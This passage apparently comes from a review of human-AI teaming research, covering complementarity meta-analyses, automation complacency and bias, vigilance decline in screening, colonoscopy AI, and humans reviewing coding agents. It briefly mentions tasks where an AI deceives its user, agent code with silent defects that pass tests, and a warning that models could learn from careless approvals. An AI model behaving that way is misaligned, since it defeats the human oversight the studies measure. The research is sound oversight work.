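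In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human and AI together were more accurate than either alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%), though some of these differences will be due to chance.

Whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference. This is surprising because the pairs of people in Bahrami's experiments did better than their better member alone only when they could talk, and so share their confidence. People may not weigh a machine's stated confidence against their own the way they weigh another person's in conversation.

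### Fake reviews and similar birds

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether each of 30 hotel reviews was real or fake. The "AI" was a set of answers that the researchers had prepared so that 22 were right, although they told participants it was 90% accurate. It got one of the 20 ordinary reviews wrong, three of the five very short ones, and four of the five with many exclamation marks. Some participants saw a warning beside the short and exclamatory reviews that stated the AI's accuracy on that kind of review.

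People alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. People who saw both the AI's answers and warnings were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every one of the AI's answers.

They could also have done much better than that by reversing the AI's answer wherever a warning appeared. When there are only two possible answers, the opposite of advice that is right 20% of the time is right 80% of the time. Someone who did this and followed the AI on the ordinary reviews would have judged 26 of the 30 correctly, or 87%. But the warnings didn't make people significantly more accurate on the reviews that carried them. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary reviews, where people relied on the AI more.

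The same design produced complementarity when people had to identify birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, and the AI was again right 73% of the time. People who had the AI's answers, along with warnings marking the species it often confused, were right 90% of the time. Without the warnings, people shown the AI's answers did worse on two similar woodpeckers than people who had no AI, because they trusted the AI even though they could tell the woodpeckers apart. Warnings therefore seem to help when people can find the right answer themselves, but few people can tell a fake review from a real one.

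### Why it matters which member is stronger

Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The bird and fake-review results fit this explanation, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

Part of the pattern follows from the definition of complementarity, which requires the pair to outperform its stronger member. When the human is stronger, any improvement over the human alone counts. When the AI is stronger, the pair has to close the whole gap between the human and the AI and then improve further. In the experiments where the AI was stronger, the pairs closed about 58% of the gap (0.74 of 1.28). This figure is approximate because the two averages do not use exactly the same scale.

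If a person kept making up 58% of the gap between herself and the AI as she tired, a fall of 10 percentage points in her own performance would lower the pair's by about 4 points. The pair would show compensation, even though it did worse than the AI throughout. If she started the shift better than the AI and ended it worse, the pair could go from doing better than either member alone to doing worse than the AI. However, these figures come from comparing different people on different tasks, and the same person may not follow this pattern as she tires.

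### Objections to the meta-analysis

Results varied widely across the experiments, which limits how well the average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace. The researchers estimated that nearly 98% of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the average loss. The average is fairly stable, since leaving out any single result, experiment or paper kept it between −0.28 and −0.19.

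A referee raised a different problem in the paper's *Peer Review Information*, the review correspondence published by Nature Human Behaviour. Hospitals and software companies often keep people involved because they fear rare but serious errors, which average accuracy barely reflects. Even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and her colleagues agreed that this may justify including a human, and proposed measures that weight errors by their severity.

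The referee's point explains why a company might accept a human–AI pair with lower average accuracy, but it assumes that the human catches the rare errors. The meta-analysis did not measure whether humans catch these errors, and research on vigilance gives reason to doubt that they do.

Another objection is that the experiments used outdated AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that they predate the most capable language models and mostly used simpler systems that sort cases into categories. There were also signs of improvement over the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2020 and 2021 showed losses of about 0.5, while those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

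Later experiments did not continue this trend. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same group extended its review to generative AI and found that people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, across 1,955 comparisons. In the only 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pairs scored 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two reviews cover different mixes of tasks, so this does not mean that pairs have got worse, but it makes it unlikely that the original loss was due only to older AI.

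Some recent human–AI pairs have outperformed either member alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the algorithm with the person and the algorithm with the language model. However, managing stock is a very different task from watching for rare targets.

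### How efficiently people use a detection aid

When a person and an AI together perform worse than the better of the two alone, the AI may have had little to add or the person may have used it badly. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing people's performance with what ideal use of the same AI would achieve.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's discriminability when using an aid with the predictions of seven models of how two judgements might combine. People judged whether patterns of coloured dots contained more blue or more orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their discriminability came closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models and fell well short of the ideal. They did about equally well whether the aid gave only an answer or also indicated how strong its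 evidence was.

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) repeated the comparison in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. Participants looked for knives in X-ray images of bags, again with a 93% reliable aid. In three experiments, the researchers varied when the aid's answer appeared, how certain participants were of what the target looked like, and how common targets were. Performance was similar throughout and came closest to a model in which people follow the aid on a random half of cases and their own judgement on the rest.

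Suppose, for example, that half of the bags contain a knife, a screener working alone is right 84% of the time, and her errors are independent of the aid's.

| How she uses the aid | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84% |
| Follows it on a random half of the bags | 89% |
| Always follows it | 93% |
| Weighs its answer ideally against her own evidence | 95% |

If she chooses at random between her own judgement and the aid's, the pair's accuracy is halfway between hers and the aid's, so it can never exceed the better of the two. Choosing this way also halves any decline in her accuracy. If her own accuracy fell from 84% to 74%, the pair's would fall from about 89% to 84%. A pair's accuracy can therefore decline less than the human's even when the pair combines its judgements poorly.

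Participants in these experiments were not professional screeners and had little time to learn when to trust the aid. But the face-matching experiment described earlier found similar inefficiency in another detection task.

### Doctors who see an AI's opinion

Even experienced professionals do not reliably benefit from AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved their accuracy when the AI was confident but reduced it when the AI was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve their judgements.

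The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent, the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, but not both.

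Physicians have had mixed results with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual references, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt the researchers had written. The physicians had no training in using GPT-4, so part of the gap between their 76% and its 92% may be due to the questions they asked, not only to a failure to accept good advice.

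A 2025 trial by Goh's group, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, gave a more favourable result. In it, 92 physicians described how they would manage patients, a question that often has no single right answer. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, which is augmentation, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial did not show complementarity.

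### A wider range of tasks in 2026

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer language model, GPT-5-mini, with 420 people recruited online. The questions covered scientific knowledge, factual searches, long documents, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time.

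In the researchers' hybrid method, people and the model answered separately, and software chose between their answers according to how confident each was, so nobody had to weigh the AI's advice. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, which is four more correct answers out of 952. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so software that always chose correctly between their answers would have done better still, reaching about 78%. But the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its mistakes.

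The researchers also tried two ways of helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individuals' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, a difference of about two answers out of 366.

About two thirds of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. The help therefore raised the share of correct advice that people accepted, but did not clearly raise their catch rate.

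In the other form of help, the model divided each question into smaller ones, asked people those it was unsure about, and combined all the answers into a final one. Xu and colleagues write that both forms of help raised people's accuracy, but in their results accuracy was 26.3% with this method and 28.4% for people without help. The method improved accuracy on factual searches and long documents but greatly reduced it on other tasks. On the deception tasks, it got every question wrong. The smaller questions there were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

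### What the human adds as AI improves

Xu's results also show that a reviewer may have little to add when the AI is stronger. Working alone, people correctly answered about 60% of the questions the model got right, but only about 29% of those it got wrong. Because they tended to miss the same questions as the model, they could correct fewer of its errors than their overall accuracy of 50% would suggest.

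A reviewer who corrected every model error that the people in the study could have corrected would still do worse than the model if she also overturned more than 13% of its correct answers. The people in the study, who had not seen the model's answers, disagreed with about 40% of its correct ones. To beat the model, a reviewer would therefore have to give up most of her mistaken disagreements with it while keeping nearly all of her correct ones.

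Human review can improve results less as the AI gets better. On a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly 98.3% of the time, even a perfect reviewer could have raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, and the researchers left these questions out of the hybrid test. GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model available, so a newer one would probably leave fewer errors for people to correct.

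However, how much a human adds depends on the kind of errors the human and the model make, as well as the number. On one of the deception tasks, people were right 83% of the time and the model 82%. People detected manipulation that resembled ordinary social tricks, while the model detected technical threats. Combining them should have allowed a large gain, but the best hybrid was only as accurate as the people alone, because the model's confidence did not show when to use the people's answers instead.

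Software can sometimes choose well which cases to give to a person and which to an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI learned to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images it predicted it would classify more accurately and gave the person the rest. People alone were right 67% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 84%. If the reviewer were tiring, the AI would have to adjust its predictions as her accuracy fell.

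Xu recruited no specialists, and experts may also add more than those participants did, although the average loss in the meta-analysis was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

### How long the sessions lasted

Most of these experiments cannot show whether a pair's performance changed during the session, because the researchers averaged each person's results over all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues did the same when they calculated their effect sizes, so a pair that improved and a pair that declined could contribute the same figure. They recorded the type of task, the type of AI and the kind of participant, among other features, but not the length of the session. Some experiments used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500.

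Cabrera and colleagues analysed accuracy by position in the session and found that it rose. With the AI and the warnings, accuracy on fake reviews improved by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or 18 points from the first to the last. On birds it improved by about 9 points. But the session lasted only about 15 minutes, whereas detection in Mackworth's experiments dropped after the first half-hour. Early learning could also hide a decline in attention, because a person may be getting better at using the AI while paying less attention to the task.

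The longer sessions also differed a lot from a watch. Xu's participants spent an average of 53 minutes on 18 varied questions, and Goh's physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Both groups had several minutes for each decision, and nearly every case required thought. People who screen mammograms or bags make a decision every minute or less, and almost all of their cases are normal. To test for compensation, an experiment would need to use screening work like this and continue until people without AI began to perform worse.

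## How attention changes when a machine is usually right

The fourth premise of the argument for pairing is that the AI's presence does not reduce what the human contributes. Whether this is true depends on how many of the software's misses a radiologist still catches once she is used to it being right.

A radiologist could miss a cancer for several reasons that look the same in the records. Reading without software, she might overlook a lesion in her third hour that she would have reported in her first, which is an example of the vigilance decrement. With software that has correctly cleared hundreds of examinations, she might glance at the next cleared image for five seconds and never look at the corner where the lesion is. Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable machine less than its error rate warrants, so her glance counts as complacency only if the software misses cancers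 often enough to justify a longer look. Or she might examine the image properly, notice a worrying shadow, and dismiss it because the software did not mark it. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice, or its failure to mark something, against other evidence.

A break can restore attention that has faded over a session, but it gives a radiologist no reason to trust the software less. She can trust it too much even on her first case of the morning.

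### Machine failures during a simulated flight

The best-known evidence for complacency comes from a flight simulation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, over four half-hour sessions. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

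After about 20 minutes with the automation, people detected 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. When people had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions, they detected the failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

In this experiment, the constant groups seem to have checked poorly because the machine's performance never changed, rather than because it was good. Those groups included people whose automation was often wrong. Yet people often cite the experiment to show that we stop checking a machine that is usually right.

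Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested the effect of reliability more directly, in two studies where people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. People trusted the system more when it was more reliable, and those who trusted it more monitored it less well. The studies also included a single automation failure over three sessions, which is closer to real work than a failure every few minutes.

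In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether time on task affects how well people detect an automation failure. The automation failed once, in either the first or last ten minutes of a half-hour session. Only about half of the people who also had to fly the aircraft noticed, and fewer noticed a late failure than an early one. Complacency and the vigilance decrement can therefore act together. But each person had only one failure to detect, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how much detection fell, and little evidence about longer sessions.

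Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. Someone doing several tasks attends mostly to those that would suffer immediately if she neglected them, such as steering, and less to the one the machine seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, she has less reason to check next time. If this explanation is right, complacency should appear mainly when people have other work to do, and it should affect experts as well as beginners. Inattention can also cause automation bias, because people sometimes look at evidence against a machine's advice without taking it in.

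An air traffic control simulation fits this account. Its designers expected people to be less alert and to detect fewer conflicts between aircraft when a computer aid that occasionally failed was helping them. The results did not support this prediction. The participants only had to monitor, and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

This is partly reassuring for mammography, since a radiologist in a reading session does little besides read images. But software that marks regions of an image can create competing tasks within one case, because she has to judge the marks and also search the rest of the image. The marks also guide where she looks first.

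### When less checking is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even a person who divides her attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine fails. To demonstrate complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer would check, given how often the machine fails and how serious a missed failure would be, and then show that people check less often.

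The earlier example shows why this standard matters if we treat its 10,000 cases as mammograms. The AI clears 8,930 of them, including 20 with cancer. At a minute each, a radiologist would take about 149 hours to read all the cleared mammograms. If she caught 12 of the 20 cancers, she would spend more than 12 hours per cancer found. If she read all 10,000 mammograms without AI and found 85 cancers, she would spend about two hours per cancer. A clinic might reasonably decide that she should spend less time on the cleared mammograms, and she would then miss some cancers without being complacent.

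In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered the objection with a task that had a clear standard for checking. They gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, and found that people checked fewer of these than they should have.

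The 1993 flight results also help answer the objection. An ideal observer would check an unreliable machine more often than a reliable one. People whose automation stayed at low reliability had the most failures to catch, and so the most reason to check. Optimal checking therefore does not easily explain why people detected failures poorly when reliability was constant.

Checking less can also be reasonable for the worker but bad for the employer. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, argues that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, he had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 applications for a software engineering job. Some had no AI, and the others had one that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time and knew how good it was.

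Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the AI's recommended candidate automatically. The difference in checking has to be large to produce this result. Suppose all the recruiters accept every correct recommendation, and those with the 85% AI catch a fifth of its errors. They are then right 88% of the time, and recruiters with the 75% AI have to catch more than 52% of its errors to beat that.

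A recruiter who reduced her checking only as much as the better AI justified should not have ended up with worse results, unless she valued the time she saved more than the accuracy she lost. The experiment cannot show whether recruiters cut back more than was justified or chose to trade accuracy for time. It also involved reviewing 44 applications, a task where people could contribute something of their own, rather than watching for a rare event for hours.

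### Rare errors among many correct answers

Even a reviewer who checks everything carefully will find rare errors hard to catch. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect by asking people to search for tools among other objects on a screen. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

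Radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal flow of work at a hospital, where cancer was rare, and radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When cancers made up half of a test set, radiologists missed 12%.

Software that is usually right makes the remaining targets rarer for the person who reviews its work. Of the 8,930 examinations that the AI clears, about 20 contain a cancer, or about one in 450. A radiologist who reads 100 of them in a session will see a cancer that the AI missed once every four or five sessions. If she caught 70% of these cancers, as people did when targets were rarest in Wolfe's experiment, she would find 14 of the 20. The real figure could well be lower, because these cancers are even rarer and some are hard for anyone to see.

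Improving the AI makes its misses even rarer. The table assumes that false alarms stay at 990 and that the radiologist accepts every correct alert.

| AI's hit rate | Cancers the AI misses | Cleared examinations per missed cancer | Cancers found in all, catch rate 60% | Cancers found in all, catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 447 | 92 | 84 |
| 90% | 10 | 892 | 96 | 92 |
| 95% | 5 | 1,783 | 98 | 96 |

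Suppose an AI goes from detecting 80 of every 100 cancers to detecting 95, and as a result the radiologist checking its work catches only 20% of the cancers it misses, down from 60%. Together they now find 96 cancers instead of 92, although she catches only one of the AI's misses instead of 12. Patients can therefore get better care even as her catch rate falls. But the drop undermines the claim that the human is a safeguard, and a safeguard matters most if the AI suddenly gets worse.

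The alerts have the opposite effect because about one in 13 of the examinations that the AI marks contains a cancer, a much higher rate than she would encounter without the software. The low-prevalence effect should make her less willing to report a cancer in an examination the AI has cleared and more willing to report one when she sees an alert, even if her eyesight and attention stay the same throughout the session.

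### Wrong advice about a visible image

Reviewers can also make mistakes when the evidence is in front of them. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 images but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

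| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. The very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, were right about twice as often as the others when the suggestions were wrong, but still less than half of the time. Part of the drop in accuracy may have come from the images themselves, if those with wrong suggestions were also harder to rate. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring ratings can lead to the same next step.

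This is evidence of automation bias rather than fatigue, since 50 mammograms is a short session. Mammography software that is wrong on 30% of images would be useless, so radiologists would see wrong advice much less often than these participants did and would get less practice rejecting it.

### Supervising cars and drones

In a partly automated car, the software steers and keeps a safe speed while the driver watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis in which one such car needed its driver to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. Drivers therefore have little to do for long periods, and researchers disagree about whether their attention fades because the job is too easy or too hard.

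McWilliams and Ward favour the first explanation, underload. In studies they review, drivers who had used the automation reported a lower workload and more mind-wandering than drivers who had steered for themselves, and their engagement fell further during the drive. However, most of these ratings come from questionnaires completed after the drive, so they do not show when attention faded or whether this caused drivers to miss a hazard.

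Greenlee and colleagues found evidence for overload. Drivers in their study watched for hazards in a simulated automated car, detected fewer of them as the drive went on, and rated the task demanding and distressing. In a second experiment, drivers did worse when vehicles passed more often and when hazards could appear in more places, a result that underload does not easily explain.

Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding* tested the two explanations against each other by showing 117 students a 45-minute video of an automated drive. About 1,350 cars came the other way, and participants had to press a key whenever one crossed the centre line, which 68 did. A third of the participants had no other task, a third also answered eight general-knowledge questions during the drive, and the rest answered eight questions about things they could see on the road, such as the speed limit. Both kinds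 of question should help participants detect the crossings if underload is the right explanation, and hinder them if overload is.

Drivers detected 98.7% of the first quarter of the hazards but 93.8% of the last quarter, and their responses slowed from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds. Over the whole drive, people who answered general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups. Mishler and Chen conclude that both explanations are partly right. In their view, any question re-engages a bored driver, but a question about the road also makes the driver look away from the oncoming cars, which cancels the benefit.

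The study measured discriminability with A′, which can fall when only the threshold has changed. But d′, calculated from the average hit and false alarm rates, also falls, from about 4.2 to 3.6. A stricter threshold therefore probably doesn't fully explain the decline, although lapses of attention could produce the same figures.

The experiment does not test complacency, because participants had no machine to rely on to detect the cars that crossed the line. It shows that the vigilance decrement affects the job automation leaves to a driver, but not that drivers would have detected more hazards if they had been steering, because no group drove by hand for comparison.

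Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, separated the effects of waiting from those of time on task. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change it made to the speed, altitude, heading or flaps followed a rule. The gap between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and short and long gaps occurred throughout the session. People responded more slowly after long gaps. They also looked around the display less after long gaps and later in the session, but other measures, such as blinks and eyelid opening, differed between the two conditions. Because the sample was so small, the experiment provides better evidence for a difference between waiting and tiring than for the size of either effect.

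Tired people do not always rely more on a machine. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones with an aid that recommended answers. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 87% for others. In the harder task, students decided whether the aid had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph. Those with the worse aid maintained their accuracy for about 45 minutes, became less accurate over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see that the mission was almost over. Accuracy fell less with the better aid.

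In the tank task, students accepted fewer of the aid's recommendations over time. The researchers had expected acceptance to rise as students tired, since accepting would save effort. Given the aid's accuracy, students agreed with it too often at the start and too rarely by the end. Acceptance may have fallen because considering the advice had itself become a chore.

A radiologist who reacted this way would dismiss more correct alerts late in a session. If the AI finds most of the cancers, the pair would then miss more of them than if her catch rate fell by the same amount. But unlike screening alerts, the drone recommendations appeared in every case, and the students were also handling several other tasks.

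### Approving the work of AI agents

People who use AI agents have to judge long pieces of finished work instead of single images. Most claims about how well they do this rest on interviews or argument, but *Looks Fine to Me* also includes an experiment that measured it. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the check but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

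Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so it depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

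Participants' confidence gave almost no indication that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But finding and repairing a defect takes time, so catching it may partly explain the extra minutes.

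Some reviewers who missed a defect had checked the work. Some of them ran general tests that could not have exposed the defect, which might reflect complacency or a lack of skill. Others produced evidence of the defect but misread it, which is closer to automation bias. An employer who recorded only whether reviewers had run a test would count both groups as having checked.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after one with a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall did no better after seeing a failed check than before. The pattern justifies a larger experiment but is not yet reliable.

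Catch rates rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, so feedback, practice or both may have helped. Their mean confidence barely changed. The agent's code was defective in two thirds of the tasks, and real agents make fewer mistakes than that. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code, reviewers should catch a smaller share of silent defects when an agent is nearly always right.

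The 12 interviews that preceded the experiment suggest how people reach that point. One person checked the system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another became careful again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Some interviewees checked less on unimportant tasks, which may be reasonable by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no new measurements, argues more broadly that agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Agents also produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who assume this can miss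 silent defects like those in the experiment.

The paper also warns that, because developers often train models on human responses, a system could learn from approvals that people gave without looking. This prediction is plausible, but the experiment on coding agents did not measure it. The experiment also doesn't show that approval fatigue caused the missed defects, since participants completed only six tasks.

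### Skills that go unused

A person who leaves the searching to a machine may eventually become worse at searching. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this decline would develop over weeks or months, and a night's sleep would not reverse it. It would make her less useful when the machine failed or was unavailable. Bainbridge raised this concern about factory operators in 1983, and people have raised it again about medical AI.

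The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, they used it in some procedures but not others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

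Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop is also larger than any effect of time of day or previous procedures in the much bigger American study of fatigue in colonoscopy.

But the researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, and they had no comparison centres that never introduced it, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The centres recorded 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, or the additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not adjust for differences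 missing from the records.

The results of procedures with AI are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without it but fewer than before it was introduced. A loss of skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss. A change in the patients or the workload could also explain it, if that change lowered detection both with and without AI.

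Even if the AI caused the drop, three months is a short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability to recognise an adenoma but got into the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen, so that they searched less actively when the software was off. That habit might disappear after a few days of unaided work, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to use AI, withdraw it, and track how often they found adenomas over the following weeks.

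## Direct tests of AI help over the course of a shift

To find out whether AI offsets a decline, researchers need to measure performance early and late in a shift, both with and without AI. The clearest examples come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the bowel, then searches for growths while slowly withdrawing it. AI software can analyse the picture as the doctor works.

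Most of these studies measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had one. If late-day patients are younger, the detection rate can fall even if the doctor misses nothing.

### Two trials at a hospital in Wuhan

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, combined two randomised trials that their group had run in 2019 and 2020. The trials tested a lesion detector and a pace monitor. The lesion detector shows an alert when it detects a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. The pace monitor tracks the time and speed of the instrument's withdrawal and reminds the doctor of areas she may have skipped when the instrument slipped. The researchers divided each half-day into early and late procedures. Early procedures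 ended before 11 a.m. or between 1 and 3 p.m., and late ones ended between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. or between 3 and 5 p.m.

| Help | Patients | Adenoma detection, early | Adenoma detection, late | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 13.7% | 5.7% | −8.0 |
| Lesion alerts | 268 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.6 |
| Pace monitor | 624 | 19.5% | 20.0% | +0.5 |
| Both | 268 | 27.8% | 35.4% | +7.5 |
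| All AI groups | 1,160 | 23.0% | 22.1% | −0.9 |

The tables show that unaided detection fell over time, although a summary box at the start of the paper gives this result backwards.

Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could eliminate the decline, because the difference between early and late was statistically significant without AI (p = 0.005) and not with it (p = 0.78). That is not enough to support the conclusion, because a non-significant difference can mean either that performance barely changed or that the study had too few patients to detect a change. With lesion alerts alone, detection fell by more points than it did without any help, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.08), partly because that group had 268 patients and the unaided group had 620.

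A better test compares the effect of AI late in the half-day with its effect early on. After adjusting for differences such as age and the reason for the examination, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.60 early and by 3.81 late. The ratio of the late figure to the early one is about 2.4, and a ratio of 1 would mean that AI helped equally at both times. The intervals below were calculated from the published ones.

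| Help | Odds ratio, early | Odds ratio, late | Late divided by early | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion alerts | 1.49 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 0.6 to 5.9 |
| Pace monitor | 1.51 | 3.56 | 2.4 | 1.1 to 5.1 |
| Both | 1.89 | 10.40 | 5.5 | 1.8 to 17 |
| All AI groups | 1.60 | 3.81 | 2.4 | 1.2 to 4.8 |

There is some evidence that the software helped more late in the half-day for the AI groups combined, but not for lesion alerts alone. The interval for lesion alerts is wide enough to include a much larger benefit late in the half-day, no difference, or a smaller benefit.

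The result also depends on the scale used. In odds, the alerts appear to have helped more later on, but in percentage points their benefit shrank from 11.6 to 9.0. The results differ because unaided detection was so low by then that a gain of 9 points more than doubled it. In percentage points, the alerts did not compensate for the decline, since detection fell slightly further with them than without them. With so few patients, the true change in benefit could be anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 8.

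### Why a pace monitor might help more than alerts

A lesion detector can mark only what the camera shows. If a tired doctor withdraws the instrument too fast or leaves a fold of the bowel unexamined, a growth there never appears on the screen. The third premise of the argument for pairing, that the AI catches what the tiring human misses, then fails no matter how good the detector is. Mammography is different because the software receives the whole image, regardless of where the radiologist looks.

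The counts in Lu's tables suggest that unaided doctors hurried more as the half-day went on. Withdrawals shorter than six minutes, the minimum in international guidelines, rose from 47% of unaided procedures early to 57% late. In the AI groups, where about three quarters of patients had a procedure with the pace monitor, the share was 19% at both times.

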